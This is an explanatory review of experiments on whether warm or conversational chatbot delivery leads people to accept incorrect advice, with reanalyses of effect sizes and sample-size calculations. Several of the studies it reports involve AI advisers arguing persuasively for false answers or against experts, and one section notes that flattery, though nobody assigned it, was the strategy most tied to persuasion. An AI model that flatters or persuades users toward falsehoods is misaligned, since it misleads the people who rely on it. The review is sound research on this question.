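The researchers wanted questions that chatbots get wrong. They took the first from a public collection of chatbot comparisons. Current models could answer most of the other questions there, so the researchers wrote the remaining five themselves. These are hard because sources conflict or because a detail of the wording is easy to miss.

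The wrong answers are tempting. French Guiana has more forest per person than Suriname, but it is a territory, not a country. Estonia gave internet access a legal basis in 2000, and the researchers chose 2009 because that is when France officially recognised it as a basic right. Wikipedia's list of megadiverse countries puts Venezuela ahead of Colombia. People who accepted one of these answers weren't necessarily careless, and looking it up might have led them to a website that confirmed it.

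Participants could look things up however they liked. A button opened Google's results for the question, and they could also send the chatbot more messages or consult another chatbot. They earned a bonus of £0.10 per question for accuracy.

### More agreement with right answers as well as wrong ones

Yazan and colleagues analysed the results with logistic models, which estimate how a factor changes the odds of an outcome. The odds are the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 2 means warmth doubled the odds, and a ratio of 1 means it made no difference. The coefficient is the logarithm of the odds ratio. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

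| Outcome | Coefficient for warmth | Odds ratio | 95% interval for the odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 0.72 | 2.05 | 1.08 to 3.92 | .030 |
| Agreed with a right answer | 0.66 | 1.93 | 0.97 to 3.84 | .057 |
| Agreed, all answers | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.94 to 2.72 | .077 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.75 | 0.42 to 1.35 | .347 |
| Answered correctly, all questions | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.89 to 1.61 | .225 |
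| Sent the chatbot a message | −0.72 | 0.49 | 0.09 to 2.52 | .388 |
| Visited another AI source | 0.24 | 1.27 | 0.28 to 5.75 | .751 |
| Visited an ordinary website | −0.59 | 0.55 | 0.10 to 3.11 | .502 |

The researchers conclude that people agreed more with the warm chatbot "specifically when it provided incorrect information", which they regard as a form of overreliance. The basis for "specifically" is that the first result in the table is statistically significant and the second is not. But the two coefficients, 0.72 and 0.66, are almost the same size, and their p-values fall just below and just above the 0.05 threshold for significance. This is not evidence that the effects differ.

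Researchers usually test whether warmth matters more for wrong answers by putting correct and incorrect answers in one model, with an interaction term that measures how much the effect of warmth depends on whether the chatbot is right. Yazan and colleagues did not include this term. Subtracting one coefficient from the other is a rough substitute. It gives a difference of 0.06, with a 95% interval from about −0.9 to +1.0 if the two estimates are treated as independent. The best guess is therefore that warmth made people more willing to accept advice of either kind, which in signal-detection terms is acceptance bias. But the interval is so wide that warmth could also have made people substantially worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, or better at it.

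The researchers' interpretation of their trust results supports this reading. Participants who trusted chatbots more agreed more with both right answers (0.54 for each standard deviation of trust) and wrong ones (0.71). The researchers take this to mean that trust helps when the chatbot is right and hurts when it is wrong. The pattern for warmth is much the same, so the same interpretation would be natural.

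With an odds ratio of 2.05, someone with a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have a 58% chance with the warm one. The average rise across a whole group would be smaller, because many people are nearly certain to accept or reject an answer whatever its tone. A rough conversion that allows for these differences gives a rise of about ten percentage points, from 40% to 50%. That would be a large effect for a greeting and some emojis. In *Rel-A.I.*, where people couldn't see the answers, greetings increased reliance by less than two percentage points on average.

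The coefficient for all answers, 0.47, is lower than both of the separate ones because coefficients in logistic models depend on how much of the other variation a model accounts for. The combined model assumes that a question which makes people likely to agree with a right answer makes them equally likely to agree with a wrong one. That is unlikely to be true, and the variation left unexplained pulls the coefficient for warmth towards zero. For the same reason, coefficients from the two separate models are only roughly comparable, which is another argument for fitting an interaction.

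### Why accuracy didn't clearly fall

If a warm tone makes people accept more wrong answers, they should get more questions wrong. Estimated accuracy when the chatbot was wrong was lower with the warm tone, but chance could easily have produced the difference.

Much of this is due to the four answer options, since people who reject the chatbot's wrong answer may pick another wrong one. Suppose that out of 100 people who see the neutral chatbot's wrong answer, 40 accept it, 35 choose the right answer and 25 choose another wrong one. A warm tone then leads ten more people to accept the chatbot's answer. If they come from the other two groups in proportion to their size, about six would otherwise have chosen the right answer and four another wrong one. Agreement therefore rises by ten points while accuracy falls by only about six, which is harder to detect.

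When the chatbot is right, everyone who agrees with it also gets the question right. So if warmth raised agreement with both right and wrong answers by ten points, users' accuracy would rise by ten points where the chatbot was right and fall by about six where it was wrong. In an experiment where half the chatbot's answers are right, users' overall accuracy would rise by about two points. The warm group's overall accuracy was slightly higher (an odds ratio of 1.20), but that difference was not significant either.

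The experiment therefore offers no evidence that the warm chatbot made people less accurate overall. As with warm version A in the earlier example, the effect in other settings would depend on how often the chatbot is right and how much harm its errors cause.

### How solid the increase in agreement is

The main result has a p-value of .030, the only one of the eight in the table below .05. If warmth had no effect on anything, eight independent tests would produce at least one p-value below .05 about a third of the time. These tests overlap, so the true figure is somewhat lower, but it is still high enough to matter. The researchers had predicted that warmth would increase agreement with the chatbot's answers in general. The model for all answers tests that prediction most directly, and its p-value was .077.

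Another problem is when the controls were measured. The statistical models adjust for participants' trust in chatbots, their confidence in each answer, their familiarity with the topic and how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues call the trust rating "baseline trust", but participants gave it at the end of the experiment, after seeing six answers from a warm or neutral chatbot. They gave the other three ratings after answering each question.

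Adjusting for something that warmth may have changed can hide part of warmth's effect. If the warm chatbot made people trust chatbots more, and that trust made them agree, adjusting for trust would remove that part of the effect from the estimate. The adjustment can also make the effect look larger than it is.

The difficulty rating is the most awkward control, because it has the largest effect in the model for wrong answers (−1.87 for each standard deviation). Someone who has just rejected the chatbot's answer will probably say that the question was hard for it, so the rating partly reflects the decision it is supposed to explain. Comparing the two groups without these controls would be easier to interpret, but the paper gives only adjusted estimates.

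Only the chatbots' first answers were fixed. If a participant asked "Are you sure?", OpenAI's GPT-4.1 searched the web and wrote a reply. Only the warm chatbot had instructions to be friendly, so the two could have defended or corrected an error differently. Ibrahim and colleagues found that an instruction to be warm can lower a model's accuracy. The effect here was probably small, since more than three quarters of participants sent no message on any one question.

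The contrast in tone was also modest, since participants rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm. The warm answers had an opening and a closing sentence that the neutral ones lacked, so extra length could explain some of the effect.

### Checking, and whether people noticed the tone

Warmth might also do harm by discouraging people from checking the advice. The browsing records show no sign of this, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule it out. The interval for warmth's effect on the odds of visiting an ordinary website includes both a 90% cut and a threefold increase.

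The estimates are imprecise because participants' checking habits varied so much. Eighty-two visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 for none. A person who always or never checks reveals little about the effect of tone. Trust in chatbots predicted checking far better than tone did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open another source and more likely to question the chatbot itself.

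Yazan and colleagues suggest that when sources conflict and people feel unsure, warmth sways them without their noticing. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust it. Four held it against the chatbot, including one who remarked on how often it was wrong despite its cheerfulness, and three said it had helped.

Silence from the other 192 is equally consistent with an unconscious influence and with no influence. The researchers also didn't test whether warmth had more effect on people who had found conflicting sources. They could have compared participants who looked answers up with those who didn't, but the groups were so small that the comparison would have been weak.

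### A warm assistant that argues against experts

The same team's second experiment, *Personalized to Persuade*, asked for a decision with no right answer. Its 407 participants, all in Britain, read about Harborview, an invented city that expects worse flooding and is considering automatic flood barriers. An expert panel has identified the risks and recommended a budget to cover them, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

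They then put a fixed list of questions to an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and made both judgements again. The assistant gave everyone the same prepared arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It had instructions not to disagree openly with the experts or recommend a decision.

The researchers varied whether the assistant's replies were warm and whether they were tailored to the participant. Warm replies opened with praise such as "Great question" and included emojis. Tailored replies explained points with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Each participant got one of the four combinations.

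| Assistant | Participants | Perceived warmth (1 to 7) | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Switched from approving to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 102 | 4.24 | 11.5 points | 41 of 68 (60.3%) |
| Neutral, tailored | 103 | 4.73 | 4.4 points | 39 of 72 (54.2%) |
| Warm, not tailored | 102 | 5.37 | 4.0 points | 42 of 73 (57.5%) |
| Warm, tailored | 100 | 5.46 | 8.2 points | 44 of 78 (56.4%) |

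The assistant that used neither warmth nor tailoring lowered confidence in the experts the most. Without tailoring, warmth reduced persuasion by 7.16 points (p = .031). Warmth and tailoring had a positive interaction of 11.25 points (p = .017), so with tailoring, warmth increased persuasion by about four points, though this increase was not statistically significant. Averaged over the tailored and untailored assistants, warmth lowered persuasion by 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 6.5 to an increase of 2.8.

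Warm chatbots were less persuasive in only one of this experiment's two comparisons, so it would be wrong to cite it as showing that they are less persuasive in general. Yazan and colleagues' untested explanation is that references to someone's hobbies suit a warm assistant but seem out of place from a neutral one. The warm and neutral replies were almost equally long, so length can't account for the effect of warmth. However, the warm replies were easier to read, and the effect of warmth without tailoring was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for readability.

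The sample was also small for an effect of this size. The researchers calculated that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.20, or nine to ten points on the confidence scale. The effect they found was smaller, so the estimate may well be exaggerated.

### No detectable change in decisions

Warmth made no detectable difference to what participants decided. The standardised coefficient for warmth without tailoring was −.042 (p = .607). In the raw counts, 57.0% of people who had first approved the budget switched to rejecting it with a warm assistant, compared with 57.1% with a neutral one.

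The experiment's stated power applies to confidence in the experts, not to these decisions. Only 291 participants had initially approved the budget and so had a decision the assistant could reverse. With that many people, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points between the warm and neutral groups. The 95% interval around the observed difference extends about 11 points either way. Warmth is therefore unlikely to have had a very large effect on decisions, but it could have raised or lowered the switching rate by five or even ten points.

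For the same reason, the two experiments don't contradict each other. The first suggests a rise of roughly ten points in agreement with wrong answers, which would barely fit inside the interval from the second. The tasks also differed. People who answered factual questions could earn a bonus and could find sources that disagreed with the chatbot, whereas nobody stood to lose anything from a bad decision about Harborview.

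A yes-or-no choice is a coarse measure, which may explain why confidence in the experts changed but decisions didn't. Someone whose confidence falls from 80 to 73 may still approve the budget. Yazan and colleagues mention this possibility, and they also mention that decisions may depend more on the person than on the assistant's style. In their data, people who said they knew more about AI were more likely to follow the assistant, and more agreeable people were less likely to.

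The task had no right answer, so the experiment cannot measure overreliance or underreliance. It does show how much influence the arguments had without warmth, since 60% of those who had first approved the budget changed their minds after talking to the plainest assistant. Some might have done so because the researchers asked them twice, and the experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered without talking to an assistant. But only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it, so most of the changes were in the direction the assistant argued for.

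### Two student theses

Two theses add a little evidence, though neither has had the scrutiny of a journal article and both have serious limitations.

In *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Oleksa (2026) gave 108 people four moral dilemmas, such as whether a junior accountant should report a mentor who has been misstating expenses. Participants marked their position on a 0–100 scale, discussed the case with a chatbot and could then change their position. The chatbot always argued for a position roughly 15 to 20 points from the participant's own. It wrote in a formal, impersonal style, in a warm style, or as a partner who used "we" and "us".

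People moved 26% of the way towards the warm chatbot's position, 19% towards the formal one's and 14% towards the partner's. These differences were not significant (p = .254). With 37 people in each of the warm and formal groups, the thesis's test could reliably detect a gap between them only if it was about 20 percentage points or more, which would mean warmth doubled the advice's influence.

The warmth manipulation also failed, as participants rated the warm chatbot 4.04 out of 7 for warmth and the formal one 4.37. This may be partly because the warm chatbot was instructed not to begin with an expression of empathy and to hold its position when people disagreed. Oleksa also suggests that current models may seem personable even when told to be impersonal, which would fit the fairly high warmth ratings of both neutral chatbots in the Yazan experiments. People did respond to something in the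 warm style, since they typically exchanged three turns with that chatbot and only one with each of the others. However, the longer conversations were not associated with greater acceptance of its advice.

Oleksa also found that among participants who were less sure of their first judgement, the warm chatbot had more influence than the formal one (28% compared with 11%, p = .031). This fits Yazan and colleagues' proposal that warmth matters most to people who are unsure. But it was one of about sixteen comparisons that Oleksa made after the main test found no effect, and it would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The result is weak evidence by itself, but it is worth testing in a larger experiment.

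In *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su, at the University of Washington, asked 227 people in the United States to read a conversation between an AI and a woman called Anna. Anna had either received a security alert or was wondering whether to keep wearing a mask, and the AI replied in either a supportive or a precise style. Participants then said how likely they would be to follow the advice in Anna's place.

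The supportive replies raised emotional trust by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale (p = .044) and may have lowered trust in the AI's competence by 0.26 points (p = .079). Only trust in its competence clearly predicted whether people said they would follow the advice. If these relationships are causal, the drop in that trust would lower willingness to follow the advice by about 0.16 points, while the gain in emotional trust would raise it by only about 0.03. Su does not report whether people who read the supportive replies were more or less willing to follow them.

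Even that comparison would be weak evidence about tone, because the supportive replies were also several times as long as the precise ones, asked Anna about her worries and offered a more personal plan. Every version also gave sensible advice, so no participant could accept a bad recommendation. The thesis is most useful as a further sign that feeling supported by an AI is different from being willing to act on its advice. Colombatto and colleagues also found this difference when they compared perceived feelings with perceived intelligence.

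### How large an experiment would have to be

None of these studies had enough participants to detect a small effect, but a small effect would matter for a product with millions of users. Suppose 40% of people accept a wrong answer from a neutral chatbot and 45% accept the same answer from a warm one. If both chatbots are wrong one time in ten, the warm one would mislead one more user in every 200 who ask a question.

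To find such a difference, an experimenter would show one wrong answer to each person and compare the two shares. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 comes from the conventional significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With shares of 0.40 and 0.45, this gives

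n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,530

The experiment would therefore need about 3,060 people in all. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

Showing each person several wrong answers reduces the number of participants needed, but the reduction is limited because someone who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept the next. The last column below assumes a correlation of 0.3 between two responses from the same person, which is plausible given how much participants differed in *The Decision to Verify*.

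| Share who accept a wrong answer, neutral and warm | People per group, one wrong answer each | People per group, three wrong answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 45% | 1,530 | 820 |
| 40% and 50% | 385 | 205 |
| 40% and 55% | 170 | 90 |

With about 100 people per group and three wrong answers each, *The Decision to Verify* could reliably detect a rise of 14 or 15 points. It had roughly an even chance of detecting a true rise of ten points. It was unlikely to detect a true rise of five, and a significant result in that case would have greatly overestimated the effect.

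Testing whether warmth makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones takes an even larger sample. Suppose warmth raises acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 45% and leaves acceptance of right answers at 80%. The experimenter has to compare the gap between the two acceptance rates across the groups, and chance affects all four rates. If each person sees one right and one wrong answer and responds to them independently, the experiment needs about 2,500 people per group. It needs fewer if people who accept one answer also tend to accept the other, because comparing each person's two responses then removes some of the differences between people.

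## Conversational delivery, checking and feedback, 2024 to 2026

Besides using greetings and emojis, chatbots are pleasant to use because they answer conversationally, write fluently and respond to what the user has just said. Experiments have often found that these broader features lead people to believe more of what they are told, including more of what is false. These results are harder to attribute to tone, because a chat differs from an article in many ways besides friendliness. Some of the experiments also tested ways to help people notice errors.

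### The same facts as an article, a chat or a voice

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 1,222 people were given short passages on general-knowledge topics. Some participants read the passages as static text laid out like a Wikipedia entry, some watched a recording of ChatGPT typing them out, and others heard them from a voice assistant modelled on Alexa. Half the passages were accurate, and the other half contained factual errors or statements that contradicted each other. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each passage was.

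Overall, people rated accurate passages as more credible than inaccurate ones. The researchers used the size of that gap to measure how well people told the two apart, and compared it between formats.

| Comparison | First experiment (556 people) | Second experiment (666 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and article | Worse with voice (p < .001) | Worse with voice (p = .008) |
| Typed chatbot and article | No clear difference (p = .212) | Worse with chatbot (p = .029) |
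| Voice and typed chatbot | Worse with voice (p = .02) | No clear difference (p = .665) |

According to the paper's abstract, people detected inaccuracies better in static text than with either conversational agent. Both experiments support this for the voice agent, but only the second supports it for the typed chatbot, which is closer to how most people use ChatGPT. Removing brand names for half the participants in the second experiment made no difference, so the reputations of Wikipedia and ChatGPT probably don't explain the result.

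Pleasantness doesn't explain the effect of the voice either. Participants rated the voice as the least enjoyable of the three formats in both experiments, yet they most consistently had trouble spotting errors in it. A simpler explanation is that listeners can't go back over a suspicious sentence. Participants found the typed chatbot clearly more enjoyable than the article only in the second experiment (4.99 compared with 4.53 out of 7), which was also the only one in which the chatbot made errors harder to spot. That may be a coincidence, since two experiments are too few to establish a pattern.

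Both conversational formats made people feel more strongly than the article did that they were dealing with an intelligent being. In the first experiment, the typed chatbot averaged 3.72 on this measure and the article 2.49. But participants reported putting about the same mental effort into all three formats, which doesn't support the idea that conversation makes people read less carefully.

The upper limit of the rating scale complicates the result. If a format makes every passage seem more credible, ratings of accurate passages may have little room to rise, while ratings of inaccurate ones can still rise. The gap would then shrink even if people could tell the passages apart as well as before, as the gap between acceptance rates did for warm version A in the earlier example.

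In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (2026), people rated the same health texts presented as a chat with a language model, an online article or a forum discussion. Average credibility did not differ significantly between the chat and the article, but false texts were rated more credible as a chat than as an article. The forum format showed a similar effect and had the highest credibility overall. If the chat and the forum share an effect, it probably comes from the conversational format rather than anything specific to AI.

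Conversation can also make people more watchful. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (2024) examined how people judge a restaurant when its grade, such as A or C, is missing. Participants were more likely to mention the missing grade after a conversation than after reading a Yelp-style listing, and they mentioned it even more often when the conversation included a pause at that point. People expect an answer to a question, so they notice an evasion in conversation, but a false answer delivered without hesitation gives them no such signal.

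### Eloquent and wrong, curt and right

Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information with a curt one that gave correct answers. People rated the two equally highly, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

This resembles the 2004 cockpit result, in which a polite aid with 60% reliability nearly matched a rude one with 80%. In both cases, a better manner made up for lower accuracy. But a tie between eloquent wrong answers and curt correct ones could result from two quite different effects on readers.

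Suppose eloquent errors and curt truths both score 5 out of 7. If curt errors score 4 and eloquent truths score 6, an error lowers the score by one point in either style, and eloquence raises it by one point. Readers notice errors equally well in both styles but rate eloquent text more generously, which is a shift in acceptance bias. If eloquent truths instead score 5.2, an error lowers the score of eloquent text by only 0.2 points. Readers have nearly stopped noticing errors in eloquent text, which is a loss of discrimination. Telling these two effects apart requires testing the missing combinations, curt errors and eloquent truths.

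Eloquence also differs from warmth. An encyclopedia can be eloquent but cold, and a fluent answer may seem better informed because it explains more.

### A chatty health assistant and a button for checking

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

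Liao and Sundar found that people considered false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. They randomly assigned the style, so this is good evidence that it caused the difference. They attribute the effect to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical, incapable of subjective judgement and insensitive to emotion. The conversational style seems to have made that belief less active. This explanation is less certain because they did not randomly assign the belief.

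The experiment used only false information, so it can't show whether people became worse at judging the assistant or would also have believed its true statements more. It also recorded credibility ratings rather than choices, and someone who finds the claim about ginger a little more believable may still be very unlikely to refuse chemotherapy.

Liao and Sundar also randomly assigned people to one of four conditions for checking the answer:

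- no way to check it
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that they had to click before they could continue
- a button that they could click if they wished.

The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Credibility fell only among people who clicked to verify, and nearly half of those who had a choice clicked.

People who choose to click may already have doubted the claim, and that doubt would both make them click and lower their ratings. Suppose half the participants are sceptics who would rate the claim 3 out of 7, and half are believers who would rate it 5. If only the sceptics click, those who click will rate the claim two points lower than the rest, even if the button has no effect.

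Comparing whole groups avoids this problem, because chance decides who is in each. Everyone in the compulsory group had to click, so the difference between that group and the one with no check measures the effect of having to verify. The optional button needs one more step. If the average rating is 5.0 without a button and 4.6 with an optional one, and half the people click, then

effect of clicking = (5.0 − 4.6) ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 points

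among those who choose to click. This works only if the button has no effect on people who ignore it, and it might have one. Some may find a product more trustworthy because it offers a check, without ever using it. A feature meant to encourage caution can even replace checking, as the diagram in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* seems to have done.

Although the icon failed, a different warning helped in a later study. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people genuine content and content with minor or major fabrications, with or without a warning about possible inaccuracies. The warning helped people detect the fabrications without lowering their belief in the genuine content. Liao and Sundar could not have observed this improvement in telling fabricated from genuine content because they used only false information.

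### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

People who use a chatbot every day might learn when to believe it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

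The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, true or false. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer, and a "mixed" one argued for each half the time. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

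The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. The labels describe the adviser's record up to then, not the quality of its last piece of advice.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, on a question people were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, on a question people were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
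| 3: AI, against a confident right answer | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI, against a confident right answer | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: AI, against a confident answer, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Another participant, against a confident answer | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, the adviser's record had no detectable effect on how persuasive it was. In the second experiment, an AI that had been wrong four times running was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. In the third, the unhelpful AI persuaded more people than the helpful one (48% versus 38%), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .351).

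People in the second experiment partly noticed the difference. When asked how often the adviser had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the helpful AI 3.0 and the unhelpful one 4.0. But they didn't act on it, which is another case where people's opinions of an adviser didn't match how much they relied on it.

The size of these effects depends on the setting, in which the advisers were allowed to lie and participants could not look anything up. In the first two experiments, people had little confidence in their answers to the last question, so about 40% would have been expected to switch by chance. The third experiment was a harder test because people were 95% confident, on average, in answers that were correct, and the AI still persuaded many of them to switch to a wrong one.

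### What people learn from feedback

Feedback seems to have made a large difference in the third experiment. The unhelpful AI persuaded 48% of people to give up a right answer without feedback and 21% with it. But feedback had the opposite effect on people with the helpful AI, which persuaded 38% without feedback and 67% with it. The last piece of advice in this experiment was always wrong, so those 67% had learned to trust the AI before it misled them. Jones and colleagues did not separately test the 29-point gap for the helpful AI, but chance alone would rarely produce one that large with about 50 people in each group.

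The same problem was more extreme in the first experiment. After the helpful AI gave four right answers, people accepted its wrong fifth answer 96% of the time, although only 24 people saw this sequence.

Lee and See's distinction between calibration and resolution helps explain this. Feedback improved people's calibration by teaching them how reliable the adviser was on average, but it didn't teach them to recognise individual errors. Knowing the average is enough when an adviser is always wrong. Ordinary chatbots are right much more often than wrong on most questions, so feedback would mostly teach people to accept their answers, including the occasional wrong one. That may still leave users better off overall, as it did for users of warm version A when 90% of the advice was right.

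Correcting a specific claim works differently from reporting an AI's track record. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could raise or lower belief in the theory. Later corrections reversed the increases, but such corrections depend on someone knowing that the AI was wrong. Instructing the model to give only accurate information required nothing of users and greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories.

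### Conversation as an aid to judgement

In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, one group had no conversation and saw only a message stating which answer was correct, much like the bare answers in Colombatto and colleagues' study. Across the different records and feedback conditions, 17% of this group switched in the last round, compared with 42% of those who talked to the AI.

Conversation was more persuasive than bare messages, but it may also have helped people judge the advice. Among participants without feedback, the AI's arguments in the first four rounds persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Bare messages persuaded 25% and 32%, so people could not tell correct messages from incorrect ones. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and the advantage for correct answers was hard to detect in the first round.

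This seems to conflict with Anderl and colleagues' finding that conversational delivery makes errors harder to spot, but the two experiments changed different things. Anderl and colleagues presented the same information in several formats, so the chat gave readers nothing extra to evaluate. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, conversation added reasons, and people could ask questions about them. Bad reasons can reveal that advice is wrong, at least to people who know something about the subject. On questions where participants were unsure, the AI in the first experiment did no better when arguing for the truth (76%) than for a falsehood (82%).

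The fourth experiment compared an AI adviser with other participants who gave advice following the same instructions. In the last round, people accepted 78% of the AI's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, compared with 65% and 33% for the human advisers. The signal-detection formulas give the following values.

| Adviser | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
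| AI (GPT-5) | 78% | 63% | 0.44 | −0.55 |
| Human | 65% | 33% | 0.83 | +0.03 |

People leaned towards accepting the AI's answers and had no such leaning with humans. They also seem to have been better at telling a human's right answers from wrong ones than an AI's, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = .271).

The AI's d′ is almost the same as the 0.43 from Berger and colleagues' pooled datasets, where most advice came as bare labels or probabilities. But people in those datasets were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted them (c = +0.63), whereas people here were eager to. The tasks were too different for a proper comparison, but the results suggest that a persuasive conversation can change how much advice people accept without making them better at choosing which advice to accept.

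The AI differed from the human advisers in much more than tone. Its messages were about four times as long, it knew more about the subjects, and 94% of the people who talked to it recognised that it was an AI. Participants found it more likeable than the humans, but the effect of likeability can't be separated from the effects of these other differences.

### Flattery that nobody assigned

Jones and colleagues also examined the advisers' strategies and found that flattery was the one most strongly associated with success. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were the best at resisting persuasion.

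The finding about flattery is the closest these experiments come to measuring the effect of a warm tone, but it doesn't establish that praise persuades, because the experiments did not randomly assign flattery. The advisers chose what to write in response to how each conversation was going. An AI is more likely to write "That's a great point" to someone who has begun to agree with it than to someone who is calling it wrong, so successful persuasion could have led to the flattery. Advisers may also have flattered people most on the questions where they had the best arguments.

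Praise had less favorable effects in experiments that assigned it. It made the untailored assistant in *Personalized to Persuade* less persuasive, and compliments made agreement seem less authentic in Sun and Wang's study. These experiments used other tasks and have their own weaknesses, but they are better evidence about cause and effect than an association found in conversations.

People can also like an AI more because it is accurate. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, where people received feedback, they rated the unhelpful AI as less likeable than the others. It had the same instructions about how to argue, so people probably liked it less because of its errors. Without feedback, people can rate an AI more favourably when it is less accurate. Costello and colleagues found that people rated the AI as more informative and collaborative when it had argued for a conspiracy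 theory than when it had argued against one.

### Whether checking or feedback would cancel an effect of tone

None of these experiments compared a warm tone with a neutral one while also giving people feedback or a way to check the advice. Liao and Sundar's comes closest, because it varied both conversational style and ways to verify in combination. But a fall in credibility among people who clicked to verify doesn't show that style stopped affecting them. If verifying lowered every rating by one point, the chattier assistant would still be rated higher by the same amount.

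There is some evidence that feedback helps people discount expressed confidence. Sah and colleagues found that confident advisers lost credibility once people learned that the advisers were repeatedly wrong. Warmth might be harder to correct this way, because "Amazing question!", unlike "I'm 95% certain", makes no claim that a wrong answer would count against. In the Clemson taxi task, polite and rude feedback led to different results even though participants learned within seconds whether each answer was right. But if warmth works by making an adviser likeable, the drop in likeability that Jones and colleagues observed suggests that repeated errors would weaken the effect.

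The effect of checking depends on who checks. Suppose that 40% of people would accept a wrong answer in a neutral tone, that 50% would accept it in a warm tone, and that everyone who checks discovers the error.

| Who checks | Misled, neutral tone | Misled, warm tone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| A random half of each group | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| A random half with the neutral tone, 40% with the warm one | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
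| Only people who would have rejected the answer anyway | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

If the people who check the chatbot's answers are typical users, checking halves the effect of warmth on how often people accept wrong advice. If a warm tone makes people check slightly less, that reduction disappears, although checking still means fewer people are misled, with or without the warm tone. If only sceptics check, checking changes nothing. In *The Decision to Verify*, everyone could search the web, but people still agreed more with the warm chatbot's wrong answers. The study's estimate of how warmth affected checking was too imprecise to show which of these cases is closest to the truth.

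An experimenter could find out by randomly assigning both the tone and a compulsory check, and giving each person one wrong answer. According to the sample-size formula from the earlier example, extended to four groups, showing that the check removes a ten-point effect completely would take about 635 people per group, assuming acceptance falls to 20% in both checked groups. Showing that the check halves the effect, as in the second row of the table, would take about 2,600 per group.

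Users who check a chatbot's advice also need to find the right answer. Liao and Sundar's participants could verify a health claim with one click, but a web search about South America's plant biodiversity might confirm the chatbot's mistake.
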